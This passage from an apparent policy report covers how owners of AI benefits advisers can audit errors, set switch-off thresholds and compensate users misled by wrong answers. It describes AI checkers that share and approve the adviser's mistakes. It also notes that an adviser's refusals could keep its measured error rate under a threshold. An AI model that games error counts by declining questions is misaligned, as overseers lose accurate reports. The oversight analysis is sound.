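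As in the pre-launch tests, high-risk topics need a separate sample. If 2% of conversations are about debts, fraud letters or appeals, the 400 checked will include only about eight of them, so the owner could check 100 more on those topics. If the serious-error rate is 10% on those topics and 1% on everything else, the overall rate is 1.2%, but pooling the 500 checks without weighting them would give about 2.9%.

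### Using AI to choose what people check

Expert time is expensive, so an owner may want software to pick out the conversations most likely to contain errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the simulation from November 2026, tests a version of this idea for benefit payments. In the simulation, experienced staff check some cases before the state pays, and the study compares three ways of choosing them:

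- A statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff search the riskiest for mistakes.
- A language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip, for staff to check.
- In a combined method, staff check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases that have no flags.

The study covers 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) with error rates of at least 6%, the level at which states will have to share the cost of benefits. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk ranking alone and 19 for flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk ranking succeeded, risk ranking typically took about seven times as much staff time. Flags alone were enough in California. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of detectable errors before the state reached the target.

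The results in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* depend on the assumptions that the language model flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are right. The paper also assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary search takes ten minutes for each part of the case and succeeds half the time. The combined method remained cheaper in most places when these figures varied, but nobody has yet shown that a real system performs this well.

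The flags also can't reveal a job that the household never mentioned, because nothing in the file points to it. An AI adviser's owner would have the same problem. A second model could flag an answer that conflicts with an official page, but it couldn't detect a lodger whom the user left out. And because a public adviser replies in seconds, the check would usually come after the user had read the answer.

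AI flags are therefore a useful addition to random audits but can't replace them. The simulation itself depended on SNAP's random reviews for its record of which cases contained errors.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second model is most useful as a checker if it gets different questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that their mistakes overlapped heavily. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

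Suppose an AI adviser gives 100 wrong answers, and a second model checks them by answering the same questions. The second model gets 40 wrong too, and in 60% of those cases it repeats the adviser's mistake, so it approves 24 wrong answers. If its mistakes were random, it would approve about 13. The checker is still worth having because it catches the other 76 errors, but an owner who relied on it to count errors would miss nearly a quarter of them.

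Using a checker from another company helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges also overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers.

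The models in that study are now old, and a checker with access to the official guidance might do better than one answering multiple-choice questions from memory. But newer research is consistent with the study's findings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the other judges, even at higher effort settings. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or something else, such as disagreement among the human raters.

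*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that checking for contradictions can't catch a shared error that is internally consistent. For example, the 2025 law raised the upper age limit for SNAP's 80-hour work rule from 54 to 64. Two models that learned the old limit would agree that a 60-year-old is exempt, and everything else they wrote could be consistent with that mistake.

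The owner should therefore test the checker with known wrong answers, as it would test human reviewers, and have people audit some of the answers the checker approves.

### Asking the same questions again

The owner can reuse the pre-launch test questions whenever something changes. They should compare the old and new answers one by one, because the total score can stay the same despite new errors. For example, a new model might correct ten of 300 answers but get ten others wrong, including some about deadlines. Changes to staff procedures also need testing, as HMRC found when it moved its employment check to the end of the process.

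Specialists must update the expected answers first, or the test will mark answers based on the old rule as correct. Specialists can also make mistakes. US Department of Labor lawyers spend more than six months compiling a survey of states' unemployment insurance laws. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used that survey to mark answers from a legal research tool that some of them had helped to develop. The tool scored 83%, but the researchers found that many of its apparent errors were omissions by the lawyers, who had missed self-employment programmes or laws allowing them in five states. Correcting the survey raised the tool's score to 92%.

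That correction focused on answers where the tool and the lawyers disagreed, so it would have missed cases where both were wrong. When an adviser's answer differs from the expected one, a specialist should read the rule before deciding which to change. The specialist should also recheck a few matching answers.

#### Answers that change without a reason

One correct answer doesn't show that the next person who asks will get the same answer. If an adviser gets a question wrong one time in five, a tester who asks it once has a 20% chance of seeing the error, while a tester who asks it ten times has an 89% chance.

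Researchers at Washington State University gave ChatGPT a series of scientific claims and asked it ten times whether research supported each one. In 2025 it gave the same answer all ten times for only 73% of the claims, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*. The 2025 model was the free ChatGPT-5 mini, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, so the result shows that inconsistent answers can be common, but not how often a current adviser would give them.

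*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, provides evidence from 2026 that is closer to benefits advice. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked by hand the replies to 22 of the questions, including some about voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and there were only a handful of clear failures of consistency. In one of these, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

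Full Fact also found errors that just repeating the same questions every day might not reveal. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A chatbot could wrongly give a Scottish claimant the same English rule every day and still pass a test that measured only consistency.

In a separate exercise in August 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about false news stories before and after publishing its corrections. Some chatbots corrected their answers afterwards, but two Gemini models kept giving wrong information about AI-generated images of Earth. Grok corrected one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly claimed that he wasn't the mayor. Although these questions were about news, they show why an owner should read the whole corrected answer, not only the sentence that was wrong.

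Advice can also vary with irrelevant details about the user. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested for this by asking 19 models for facts on 15 topics, repeating each request with 100 personas. For benefits, testers could ask about a reporting deadline as a nurse, a builder and a recent graduate whose circumstances are otherwise the same. If the rule treats all three alike, the deadline should be the same. Answers may need to differ when a detail matters. For example, a current student may come under different SNAP rules.

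### Finding out what happened to users

None of these checks shows what people did with the advice. The owner can ask a random sample of users for permission to contact them about six weeks later. A specialist then asks whether they applied, reported the change or met the deadline, and what the agency decided. If the adviser told someone not to apply, the specialist should work out their eligibility from scratch, because this is one of the few ways to find eligible people who gave up.

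Low response rates can make the results almost useless. Suppose the owner contacts 200 people, 50 reply, and three of those 50 (6%) lost money because of wrong advice. The true share of the 200 could be anywhere from 1.5% to 76.5%, depending on what happened to the 150 who didn't reply. It is better to try several times to reach 100 people than to email 1,000 people once.

When the agency's decision differs from the AI adviser's advice, a specialist should check both against the rule, because the agency may have made the mistake.

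### Deciding when to restrict the adviser or switch it off

The owner needs an error register, a single list of confirmed and suspected faults from every check, complaint and appeal ruling. Each entry should include:

- the question, the answer and the rule that should have applied
- the version of the model and guidance in use that day
- how serious the error is, and how many other people may have received it
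- the cause, the correction and the result of the next replay
- the person responsible and the date by which they must act

One named official should be responsible for the whole register and have the power to switch the adviser off without asking the team that built it. That official should also set the thresholds for action before launch, because managers will have reasons to wait for more evidence once a fault appears. HMRC, for example, kept opening enquiries for two weeks after it began to realise something was wrong. The figures below are examples, which the official should adapt to the number of users and the possible harm.

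| Action | Example of a threshold | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the answer | One confirmed serious error | A specialist finds the cause, searches the logs and replays the question set |
| Restrict the topic to official text and a human contact | The same serious error in two users' conversations, or one that staff can't correct within a day | 300 new test questions on the topic without a serious error |
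| Switch off the adviser | Five serious errors in a random audit of 400 answers, or a serious fault whose extent nobody can establish within a day | A full new test, approved by someone outside the team |

The threshold of five limits false alarms. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, an audit of 400 will find five or more only about 5% of the time. If the rate rises to 2%, the audit will find that many about 90% of the time. These figures hold only if reviewers notice every serious error, so an owner whose reviewers miss many should choose a lower threshold.

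SNAP also has a threshold set in advance. States with an error rate of 6% or more must send USDA a plan for correcting the causes, and most of them could have to start sharing the cost of benefits in October 2027. A penalty that large also gives states a reason to hide errors. The people who count an AI adviser's errors should therefore not work for the manager whose project might close. They should also record how often the adviser declines to answer, since refusals could keep its error rate below the threshold.

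Switching off the adviser also removes its correct answers, so when the owner knows which topic is faulty, restricting that topic is usually better. Staff should practise both switching off the adviser and restricting a topic before launch, including at night and at weekends if the adviser runs then.

#### Letting outsiders test it

Outsiders should be able to test the adviser too, as reporters did with New York's MyCity. Full Fact argues that independent auditors from outside AI companies should have access to the companies' systems. For a benefits adviser, testers from charities, universities and the press need the results of past audits, a record of changes to the model and guidance, and accounts that let them ask many questions without being blocked. They also need a contact who must reply to error reports by a fixed date. The test questions that the owner hides from the developers should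 stay hidden from outsiders too.

### Monitoring and claimants' privacy

To audit an AI adviser, somebody has to read what claimants wrote to it. A woman who asks whether she must report a lodger may be revealing that she hasn't reported one. If the agency's fraud investigators can read her question, she takes a risk by asking how to follow the rules. Some people in her position won't ask. Others will ask without mentioning the lodger, which makes the advice worse and hides the problem from the auditors.

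Removing names and claim numbers helps but doesn't make every conversation anonymous. Someone who mentions a small town, a rare illness and a family of six may still be identifiable. Full anonymity would also prevent the owner from warning people who received a wrong answer or repairing the harm. The owner could instead give each conversation a random reference number and let users leave contact details, which a separate team stores and uses only for corrections and follow-up.

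Much of the routine needs no claimant data, because replays and repeated questions can use invented cases. The owner should use invented cases wherever possible. In a random audit of 400 out of 9,000 conversations, people read about 4% of them. That intrusion seems justified, since unexpected faults could otherwise continue for months. Having staff read every conversation would be much harder to justify. Automated scanning of every conversation is easier to justify than that but harder to justify than the audit, and users should know about it even if no person sees the text.

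Fraud investigators should have no access to the logs. The agency would lose some evidence of real fraud, but probably not much, because it has wage records and other data, and people who intend to cheat have little reason to tell a government chatbot. A charity running the chatbot may earn claimants' trust more easily, although a court could still order it to hand over its logs. The chatbot's owner should tell users who can obtain their conversations, and should delete those conversations once the audit and follow-up are complete.

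## Showing the evidence and paying for wrong advice

Some people will get wrong answers from an AI adviser, however well its owner tests and monitors it. Most owners respond by telling users to check the answers, as *About GOV.UK Chat* does. LITRG advises users to read the whole answer, open the linked pages and take a screenshot, and reminds them that taxpayers are responsible for following the tax rules.

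That is good advice for an individual, but it shifts the checking from the owner to the user. Checking each of the 15,000 or so answers that GOV.UK Chat gave in its first seven weeks for five minutes would have taken users 1,250 hours, and they would often have repeated one another's work. Many would also have missed any mistakes. The pensioner whom the chatbot told to keep a winter fuel payment could open the right page and still not realise that rent counts as income.

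### Is a warning like a reversed burden of proof?

Robodebt made people disprove debts that the government had not proved. An organisation that warns users to check its AI adviser's answers also leaves them to find its mistakes, even though it has the rules, the specialists and the records.

Unlike a Robodebt notice, a warning isn't a claim that someone owes money. It may be an honest description of what the tool can't do, and leaving it out would be worse. Opening a linked page takes a few minutes, while people who received Robodebt notices needed payslips from years before.

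The resemblance is much closer if an agency later uses the warning against the user. Suppose an official adviser wrongly tells a woman that she needn't report a pay rise. The agency overpays her, demands the money back with a penalty, and answers her complaint by pointing to the warning. She has to prove what the adviser told her months ago, and she probably can't without a copy of the advice. An owner should use a warning to tell people about the tool's limits, and settle separately who pays when the tool is wrong.

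Officials may not expect people to rely on these tools. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) reports interviews with US federal officials responsible for chatbots and similar tools that explained the law. Some suggested that users didn't really rely on the answers, because they would still have to fill in a form before anything happened. One of these officials admitted that the agency had no general notice telling users that the information wasn't binding. All the officials agreed that, legally, users could not rely on it.

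### What a high-stakes answer should show

A claimant usually knows her own circumstances better than the adviser does, but she doesn't know the rules. A good answer therefore asks her to check the facts and leaves the owner to check the law. Where a mistake would be a serious error, the adviser should show:

- the facts it assumed
- any important facts it still doesn't have
- the rule it used, with a link, the date the rule took effect and the date someone last checked it
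- what would change the answer
- any deadline, and what to do before it
- a way to keep a copy

Blank and Osofsky recommend several of these features. They want agencies to state the date from which a tool's information applies, keep a public archive of old answers, and let users download a record of everything they entered and everything the tool replied. They also want a short notice wherever the law is unsettled or a court has disagreed with the agency. None of the tools they studied gave such a date, and no official they interviewed knew of such an archive. The Interactive Tax Assistant, run by the US tax authority, offered no downloadable record before June 2022.

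#### An example: reduced hours

A 45-year-old man in good health lives alone and receives SNAP. On 1 May his employer cuts his hours from 90 a month to 70, and two weeks later he asks an AI adviser whether he has to tell anyone. A poor answer might read:

> You should report changes in your circumstances. If your income has gone down, your benefit may go up. This information may contain errors, so please check with your local office.

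Each sentence in the answer is reasonable, but he could lose his benefit by relying on it. It suggests that the cut can only help him and doesn't mention the 80-hour work rule or a deadline. The warning also doesn't specify what he should check.

A better adviser would first ask his age, whether he lives with children and how many hours he now works. It could then give the answer below. The manual and dates are invented, and a real answer would use his state's.

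| Part of the answer | What he would see |
|---|---|
| Answer and deadline | Yes, report the cut by 10 June. You are now below 80 hours a month, which could end your SNAP benefit within three months. |
| Facts assumed | You are 45, live alone, and have worked 70 hours a month since 1 May. |
| Facts missing | Does a health problem limit your work? Do you do any training or volunteering? |
| Rule | State SNAP manual, "Work rules for adults", in force since 1 November. Last checked on 12 May. |
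| What would change the answer | Ten hours a month of approved training or volunteering could bring you back to 80. The rule may not apply if your health limits your work. |
| What to do next | Report online or by phone, and ask about training places. |
| Your copy | Download this conversation, with today's date and a reference number. |

If the adviser had misread 70 hours as 70 hours a fortnight, he would see the mistake at once, even if he knew nothing about SNAP. The answer also tells him something he can do to keep his benefit.

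A longer answer is useful only if people read it. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that users didn't want much text, and in usability tests some people asked a follow-up question that the tool had already answered. The first line should therefore contain the answer, any condition that could reverse it (such as the income threshold in the winter fuel case), the deadline and the most serious consequence, with the rest underneath. Citations may raise trust without improving accuracy, so an owner should test whether people who see this layout make better decisions.

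### The man who followed an out-of-date form

In the United States, a person who follows wrong official advice often bears the loss. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990).

Charles Richmond, a Navy welder in San Diego, retired because of poor eyesight and received a disability annuity. He drove a school bus part-time. Under the original rule, he would lose the annuity if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay two years in a row. In 1982, Congress shortened the period to one year.

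In 1986 Richmond had a chance to work overtime, so he asked the Navy's personnel office how much he could earn. A specialist told him the old two-year rule and gave him an official form that also stated it, which had been correct in 1981. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986, went over the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. An AI adviser that relies on an out-of-date page would make the same mistake.

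Richmond argued that the government should have to honour what its staff had told him. He was invoking *estoppel*, a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two.

Justice Kennedy, writing for six justices, relied on the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only as a statute allows. The statute denied Richmond the payments, so no court could order them. Otherwise, he reasoned, officials who disliked a limit set by Congress could cancel it by telling people it didn't apply. He also noted that the law allowing people to sue the federal government for some kinds of harm excludes claims based on false information.

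Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the Constitution did not bear on the case, because Congress had already set aside money for these annuities. He felt bound by an earlier case in which an official had wrongly told a farmer that his whole crop was insured. Stevens also pointed out that Richmond's extra wages made up for part of his loss. In fact, Richmond earned about $7,400 more in 1986 than his average for the previous four years, so even after the loss he was roughly $3,400 better off before tax. Someone wrongly advised not to apply for SNAP has no extra wages to offset the lost benefits.

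In dissent, Justice Marshall wrote that Richmond had asked the right question, received an official answer and relied on it. He would have let courts make exceptions when refusing to pay would be seriously unjust.

The ruling covers claims for money that a statute doesn't allow. It doesn't settle whether an agency can penalise someone for following its advice, and Congress can still help people who were given wrong advice. Congress had done so a year earlier, in a 1989 law passed after the Court rejected a claim from a woman who had not filed a written Social Security application in time. Under that law, someone who doesn't apply because an official gave them wrong information about their eligibility is treated as having applied on the day they received that information, or on the day they became eligible, if that was later.

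This remedy suits someone whose adviser wrongly told them not to apply. But the law refers to misinformation from an "officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration, so a person misled by the agency's chatbot would have to argue that the chatbot counts as one. Legislators who want such a rule to cover AI advisers should explicitly mention automated tools.

### When official advice leads to a debt

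Richmond wanted money that the government had not paid. More often, an agency has paid too much and wants the money back. The rules on debts caused by an agency's own mistake differ widely:

- SNAP agencies normally have to pursue these debts too, but they can reduce a debt that a household couldn't repay within three years.
- The US Social Security Administration can waive a debt if the person was not at fault and repayment would leave them short of money for ordinary living costs or be unfair. Its regulations treat people as not at fault if they accepted the money because an official source in the agency misinformed them about the law.
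- Britain can recover any overpayment of Universal Credit, its main benefit for working-age people, whoever caused it. Officials may choose to waive the debt.
- Australia must waive any part of a debt caused solely by the government's administrative error if the person received the money in good faith, subject to a time condition.

These rules work best when the mistake appears in the agency's records, such as a wrong figure typed by an official. Wrong advice is harder to prove. If an AI adviser tells a woman that she doesn't need to report a pay rise, the agency's file will show only that she didn't report it. Staff will probably record the overpayment as her mistake unless she has a copy of the advice. Even with a copy, she might fail Australia's test, because the government could argue that her failure to report partly caused the overpayment.

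#### Protection for people who rely on official tools

Blank and Osofsky point out in *Automating Federal Agencies* that a taxpayer who follows wrong advice from a US government tool may owe a penalty as well as the unpaid tax. They found that the Interactive Tax Assistant sometimes allowed deductions that the law doesn't allow and sometimes refused legitimate ones, partly because its yes-or-no questions hid uncertainty in the law.

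In their 2023 study, Blank and Osofsky propose that users who reasonably rely on any official tool should have a defence against penalties. When a tool gives everyone the same text, they would also let users hold the agency to it. Their example is Emma, the US immigration service's virtual assistant, which told everyone who asked that brief trips abroad usually don't affect permanent residence.

They would not make an agency honour an answer that depends on facts the user typed in, because the answer is only as good as those facts and some users might cheat. For example, someone could ask whether they can deduct the cost of equipment without mentioning that it isn't for a business.

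The stronger protection might help fewer people than it seems to. Blank and Osofsky defend it for statements that don't conflict with the law, but Richmond's form did conflict with the law. The protection would also cover few answers from a language model. The officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed ran tools that could give only text approved in advance, while GOV.UK Chat writes a new answer each time and takes the user's earlier messages into account. Most of its answers therefore depend partly on what the user typed, so under this proposal people who relied on them would probably be protected only from penalties.

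### Companies and their chatbots

Courts have been less forgiving of companies. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Its reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which didn't allow claims after travel.

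Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said and that Moffatt could have found the right rule on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It considered the chatbot part of the website and saw no reason why customers should check one part against another. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and an employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. The tribunal awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares, C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

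Moffatt and Richmond both relied on wrong information that an organisation had itself provided, but Moffatt sought money from a company, while Richmond sought it from the Treasury. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling him a service. Someone who gets free advice from a charity or an agency would have to establish that duty on some other ground.

The ruling also offers little guidance on warnings, because it doesn't mention one on the chatbot. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, the lawyer Barry Sookman asked whether it is reasonable to rely on AI when you know it can be unreliable. A court in the US state of Georgia gave weight to that point in 2025, when it rejected the radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, but the journalist who received the answer had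 seen warnings about errors and didn't believe it. That case was about damage to a reputation, and the result might have been different for someone who had acted on a wrong answer and lost money.

German courts have since taken a stricter view:

- In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had told people that its two directors were specialist surgeons. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, had learned only from accurate material, and was talking to people who knew that AI makes mistakes. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic had enough control to be responsible. It had proved this itself by adding an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false answers.
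- Later that month, a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users know they should verify such summaries. The court rejected this, partly because the claims didn't appear in the search results and only Google could correct the system, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*.
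- A court in Aachen issued a similar interim order over false claims about a senior hospital doctor in Google's AI Mode, as Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reports.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Hamm and Air Canada rulings as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. That seems right for false claims about a company's own staff or prices. But the German courts ordered the companies to stop making the statements and didn't compensate anyone who had acted on them. The Hamm ruling was also open to appeal in June, according to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026). None of these cases shows that a claimant could recover a lost benefit from the owner of an AI adviser.

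### Comparing ways to share the loss

The right remedy depends on how the advice was wrong. In one example, an adviser wrongly tells a woman that she needn't report a pay rise. The agency overpays her by $180 and adds a $50 penalty. In another, an adviser wrongly tells her not to apply, and she misses six months of benefit at $200 a month.

| Remedy | Told not to report | Told not to apply |
|---|---|---|
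| None, so the user bears the loss | She owes $230 | She loses $1,200 |
| Protection from penalties | She owes $180 | She loses $1,200 |
| Waiver of the debt and penalty | She owes nothing | She loses $1,200 |
| Backdated application | No effect | The agency pays her $1,200 |
| Compensation by the adviser's operator | She owes $180, and the operator covers the $50 | The operator pays her $1,200 |

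In the first example, compensation would help the woman less than a waiver. The Air Canada tribunal aimed to put Moffatt where he would have been if the chatbot had been right. With correct advice, the woman would have reported her pay rise and never received the extra $180, so on that measure she has lost only the $50. A waiver leaves her $180 better off than correct advice would have. The case for a waiver is that she has probably spent the money in good faith and may have to go without food or fall behind on rent to repay it.

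The strongest case is for protecting people from penalties when they follow wrong advice. Penalties are meant for people who were careless or dishonest, and someone who gave accurate facts and followed the advice was neither. The same is true if the advice came from a charity or a general chatbot, although following an official tool is easier to defend as reasonable.

The case for backdating is also strong when the agency's own adviser was wrong. The woman met the conditions all along, so the public would have paid her the $1,200 if the advice had been right. An agency could combine these two protections with a waiver for people who would struggle to repay. Compensation would then cover other direct losses, such as a late-payment charge on her rent.

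### Objections to protecting users

#### The cost to the public

The U.S. Supreme Court feared that claims like Richmond's would drain public funds unpredictably, and that defending against even the weak ones would be expensive. Marshall replied that lower courts had been considering such claims for almost 30 years without any noticeable drain.

The owner of an AI adviser can at least estimate the cost of covering losses from its wrong answers. Suppose the adviser gives 15,000 answers, between 75 and 300 of them cause a loss, and the average loss is £300. Covering those losses in full would cost £22,500 to £90,000, or £1.50 to £6 an answer. If the owner refused, a few hundred people at most would bear losses averaging £300 each, and the owner would have less reason to prevent the next error.

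The estimate is least reliable for systematic errors. One outdated page could mislead 1,000 people and cost £300,000 at once. A government can absorb that loss more easily than a charity, and a cap on each claim would help limit it.

#### False claims of reliance

People could claim advice they never received, or leave out facts to get the answer they want. False claims about advice are less of a problem with software than with a phone call, because the software can produce an exact record. Screenshots are easy to fake, so the downloaded copy should carry a digital signature, a code that shows whether anyone has altered the text. The agency could then verify a copy the claimant chooses to show it, even after deleting its own log.

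The list of assumed facts helps with the second problem. An answer that assumes a man lives alone doesn't protect him if he lives with his wife. Blank and Osofsky would also require reliance to be reasonable, and note that some agencies already make people disclose the source they relied on before they can use it as a defence. These conditions shouldn't deny protection to an honest claimant, such as one who left out a lodger because the adviser never asked about other people in the home.

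#### Operators may withdraw the service

Kennedy warned that if the government had to pay for mistaken advice, it might give less advice, and that people who couldn't afford private advice would lose most. This is the most serious objection to paying for wrong advice about benefits, because many claimants have nowhere else to ask. Blank and Osofsky expect officials to take more care over answers that bind their agency, but this could also lead officials to refuse to answer more often.

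The Hamm clinic's response shows both possibilities. It switched the chatbot off as soon as it received the complaint, then brought it back with a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist, so patients could no longer use it to ask about the doctors' specialist qualifications. An AI adviser that avoided every question about overpayments for the same reason would be much less useful.

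The risk depends on which protection the law requires. Waiving a penalty costs an agency little and a charity nothing, so neither has much reason to withdraw. Having to pay unlimited compensation could force a small charity to close its service after one bad error. Governments could instead cover larger losses from a common fund, paid into by agencies and the companies that sell them advisers. Charities would then only have to correct the error, warn the people affected and give them the records they need to claim.

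## Challenging advice and decisions, and repairing the harm

Waivers, backdating and compensation help only people who can get somebody to look at their case. The failures of automated benefits systems suggest what an effective challenge needs:

- The claimant hears about the decision before losing any money.
- The notice gives reasons specific enough to check.
- The claimant can reach a person who has the power to change the result.
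- Payments continue, and debt collection stops, until that person has decided.
- Someone can help the claimant with the case.
- If the challenge succeeds, the agency corrects the same fault for everyone else it affected.

A process for challenging decisions can fail because it lacks one element. Arkansas patients could talk to a nurse, but the nurse couldn't change their hours of care. Some people won their Robodebt cases at a tribunal, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

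The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. It also recommended that officials tell senior staff about important tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-level rulings that settle significant points of law.

### Keeping payments going until a hearing

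In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required agencies to offer a hearing before they end welfare payments. New York City had given recipients seven days' notice, during which they could object in writing, but they could argue their case to an official in person only after the payments had stopped.

The Court ruled against the city by five votes to three. Justice Brennan reasoned that an eligible person who loses this money may have nothing to live on while waiting, and must look for food and rent instead of preparing a case. He also thought letters were a poor substitute for a hearing, because most recipients could not write effectively or get professional help. In dissent, Justice Black predicted that if agencies couldn't end payments quickly, they would take longer to approve people.

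The Court declined to extend the rule to Social Security disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. Similar reasoning would count against HMRC's Child Benefit rollout, where one simple check before suspending payments would have spared thousands of eligible families.

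Under SNAP, a state must usually give at least ten days' notice before it cuts or ends a benefit partway through an approved period. A household that asks for a hearing within the notice period normally keeps its old benefit until the hearing decision or the end of the approved period. If it loses the hearing, it owes the difference between what it received and what it was due. For example, a household that keeps a $200 monthly benefit during a two-month wait receives $400 for food, which it may have to repay.

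A household can ask for a hearing up to 90 days after a SNAP decision, but its payments may stop unless it asks by the earlier deadline for keeping benefits during the appeal. An AI adviser that explains a SNAP notice should therefore give the earlier deadline first and mention that the household may have to repay those benefits if it loses.

### Getting through to someone

A right to speak to an official does little for people who can't reach one. *Due Process on Hold* examines *Holmes v. Knodell*, a court case about Missouri's SNAP phone lines. Applicants had to complete an interview within 30 days of applying, and the state expected them to call in for it. Some called ten or twenty times without success. Callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. About half of all refusals were for procedural failures such as a missed interview.

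The judge found that the state had violated due process. According to the paper, this may be the first time a court has reached that conclusion about a call centre or similar operation.

Agencies often use a standard formula to decide how many staff a call centre needs. It assumes that callers who hang up don't call back, but SNAP applicants have nowhere else to go. Suppose 1,000 people each need one interview, callers abandon 32% of calls, and everyone redials until they get through. Then

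total calls = 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1,470

The extra calls lengthen the queue, so more people hang up. If callers abandoned half the calls, the total would reach 2,000. An agency that ignores redialling will hire too few people to answer the phones.

Missouri estimated that it needed more than 400 staff working only on calls to answer 80% of them within two minutes. It had 200 to 300, who split their time among several tasks. *Due Process on Hold* uses a model to predict that the state could get a similar improvement with fewer new staff if it also shortened calls or renewed approvals less often. The paper also cites field experiments. In Los Angeles, letting applicants call for an interview when it suited them raised approvals by 6%. In Boulder County, Colorado, people who got text reminders about flexible interviews were 10% more likely to complete one than people who got letters.

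The harm in Missouri is harder to repair than harm from a coding mistake. In *Barry v. Lyon*, an earlier case, an automated match had added an eligibility condition that federal law didn't contain, and the state could fix the fault by removing the match. Missouri had no single rule to remove, so to repair the harm to everyone, it would have to find the people it had refused for missing an interview and offer them another one.

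### Reasons that someone can check

A notice can arrive on time and still give reasons that don't support the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built software to look for this problem in CalFresh cases:

1. A language model turns California's policy manual into formal rules.
2. Other software extracts the agency's explanation, its decision and the facts from the record of a hearing.
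3. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, compares the explanation with the rules.
4. If they conflict, the solver finds a minimal set of statements that can't all be true, and the software identifies the legal provisions behind them.

For example, a notice might explain that the woman's application was refused because she is a student. SNAP's rules make an exception for students who work at least 20 hours a week. If the record shows that she works 25, that explanation cannot justify the refusal.

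A failed check means the explanation is inadequate, not that the decision was wrong, since the woman might have been ineligible for another reason. A notice could also pass the check with false facts, such as one job counted twice. The researchers used 50 hearing cases, all involving people who had challenged their decisions, so the cases can't show how common bad notices are.

An agency could run such a check before sending a letter, when correcting the reasons takes almost no effort. A person would still need to read the notices that fail, because the language model may have mistranslated the manual.

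### Challenging advice

An appeal normally needs a decision, and an AI adviser's answer isn't one. Its owner therefore has to create another route:

- **Transcript.** The user can save the conversation.
- **Correction request.** A specialist must reply within a fixed time, such as two working days if a deadline is close and ten if not.
- **Formal decision.** If the user still disagrees, the agency takes an application or a report of a change and issues a decision that the user can appeal.
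- **Late claims.** The agency accepts a late claim or appeal if wrong advice caused the delay.
- **Search for others.** The owner looks for everyone who received the same wrong answer.

Handling correction requests need not take much staff time. If 1% of 15,000 answers led to a request and each took 20 minutes, specialists would spend 50 hours on them. The time limit matters more than the exact procedure, because a correction that arrives after the claimant's deadline may be useless.

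A charity can correct its own adviser's answer but can't issue the formal benefits decision. Before sending people to the agency, the specialist should warn them that they may need legal advice first if they are worried about their immigration status or a past failure to report income.

#### One wrong answer, from report to repair

In this invented example, a state runs its own AI adviser. SNAP's income limits rise on 1 October, but the adviser's search program keeps using the page with last year's limits.

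| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 October | The adviser tells a woman that she earns slightly too much for SNAP. She saves the answer, which shows the limit it used, and doesn't apply. |
| 8 December | A charity caseworker sees the old limit and sends in a correction request with the transcript. |
| 9 December | A specialist confirms the error and tells the woman to apply that day. The owner restricts questions about income limits to official text. |
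| 11 December | The owner finds the cause, replaces the page and searches the logs for answers that used the old limit. |
| 15 December | The owner contacts the people affected and replays the test questions. |
| 6 January | The agency approves the woman's claim and pays her from 14 October. |

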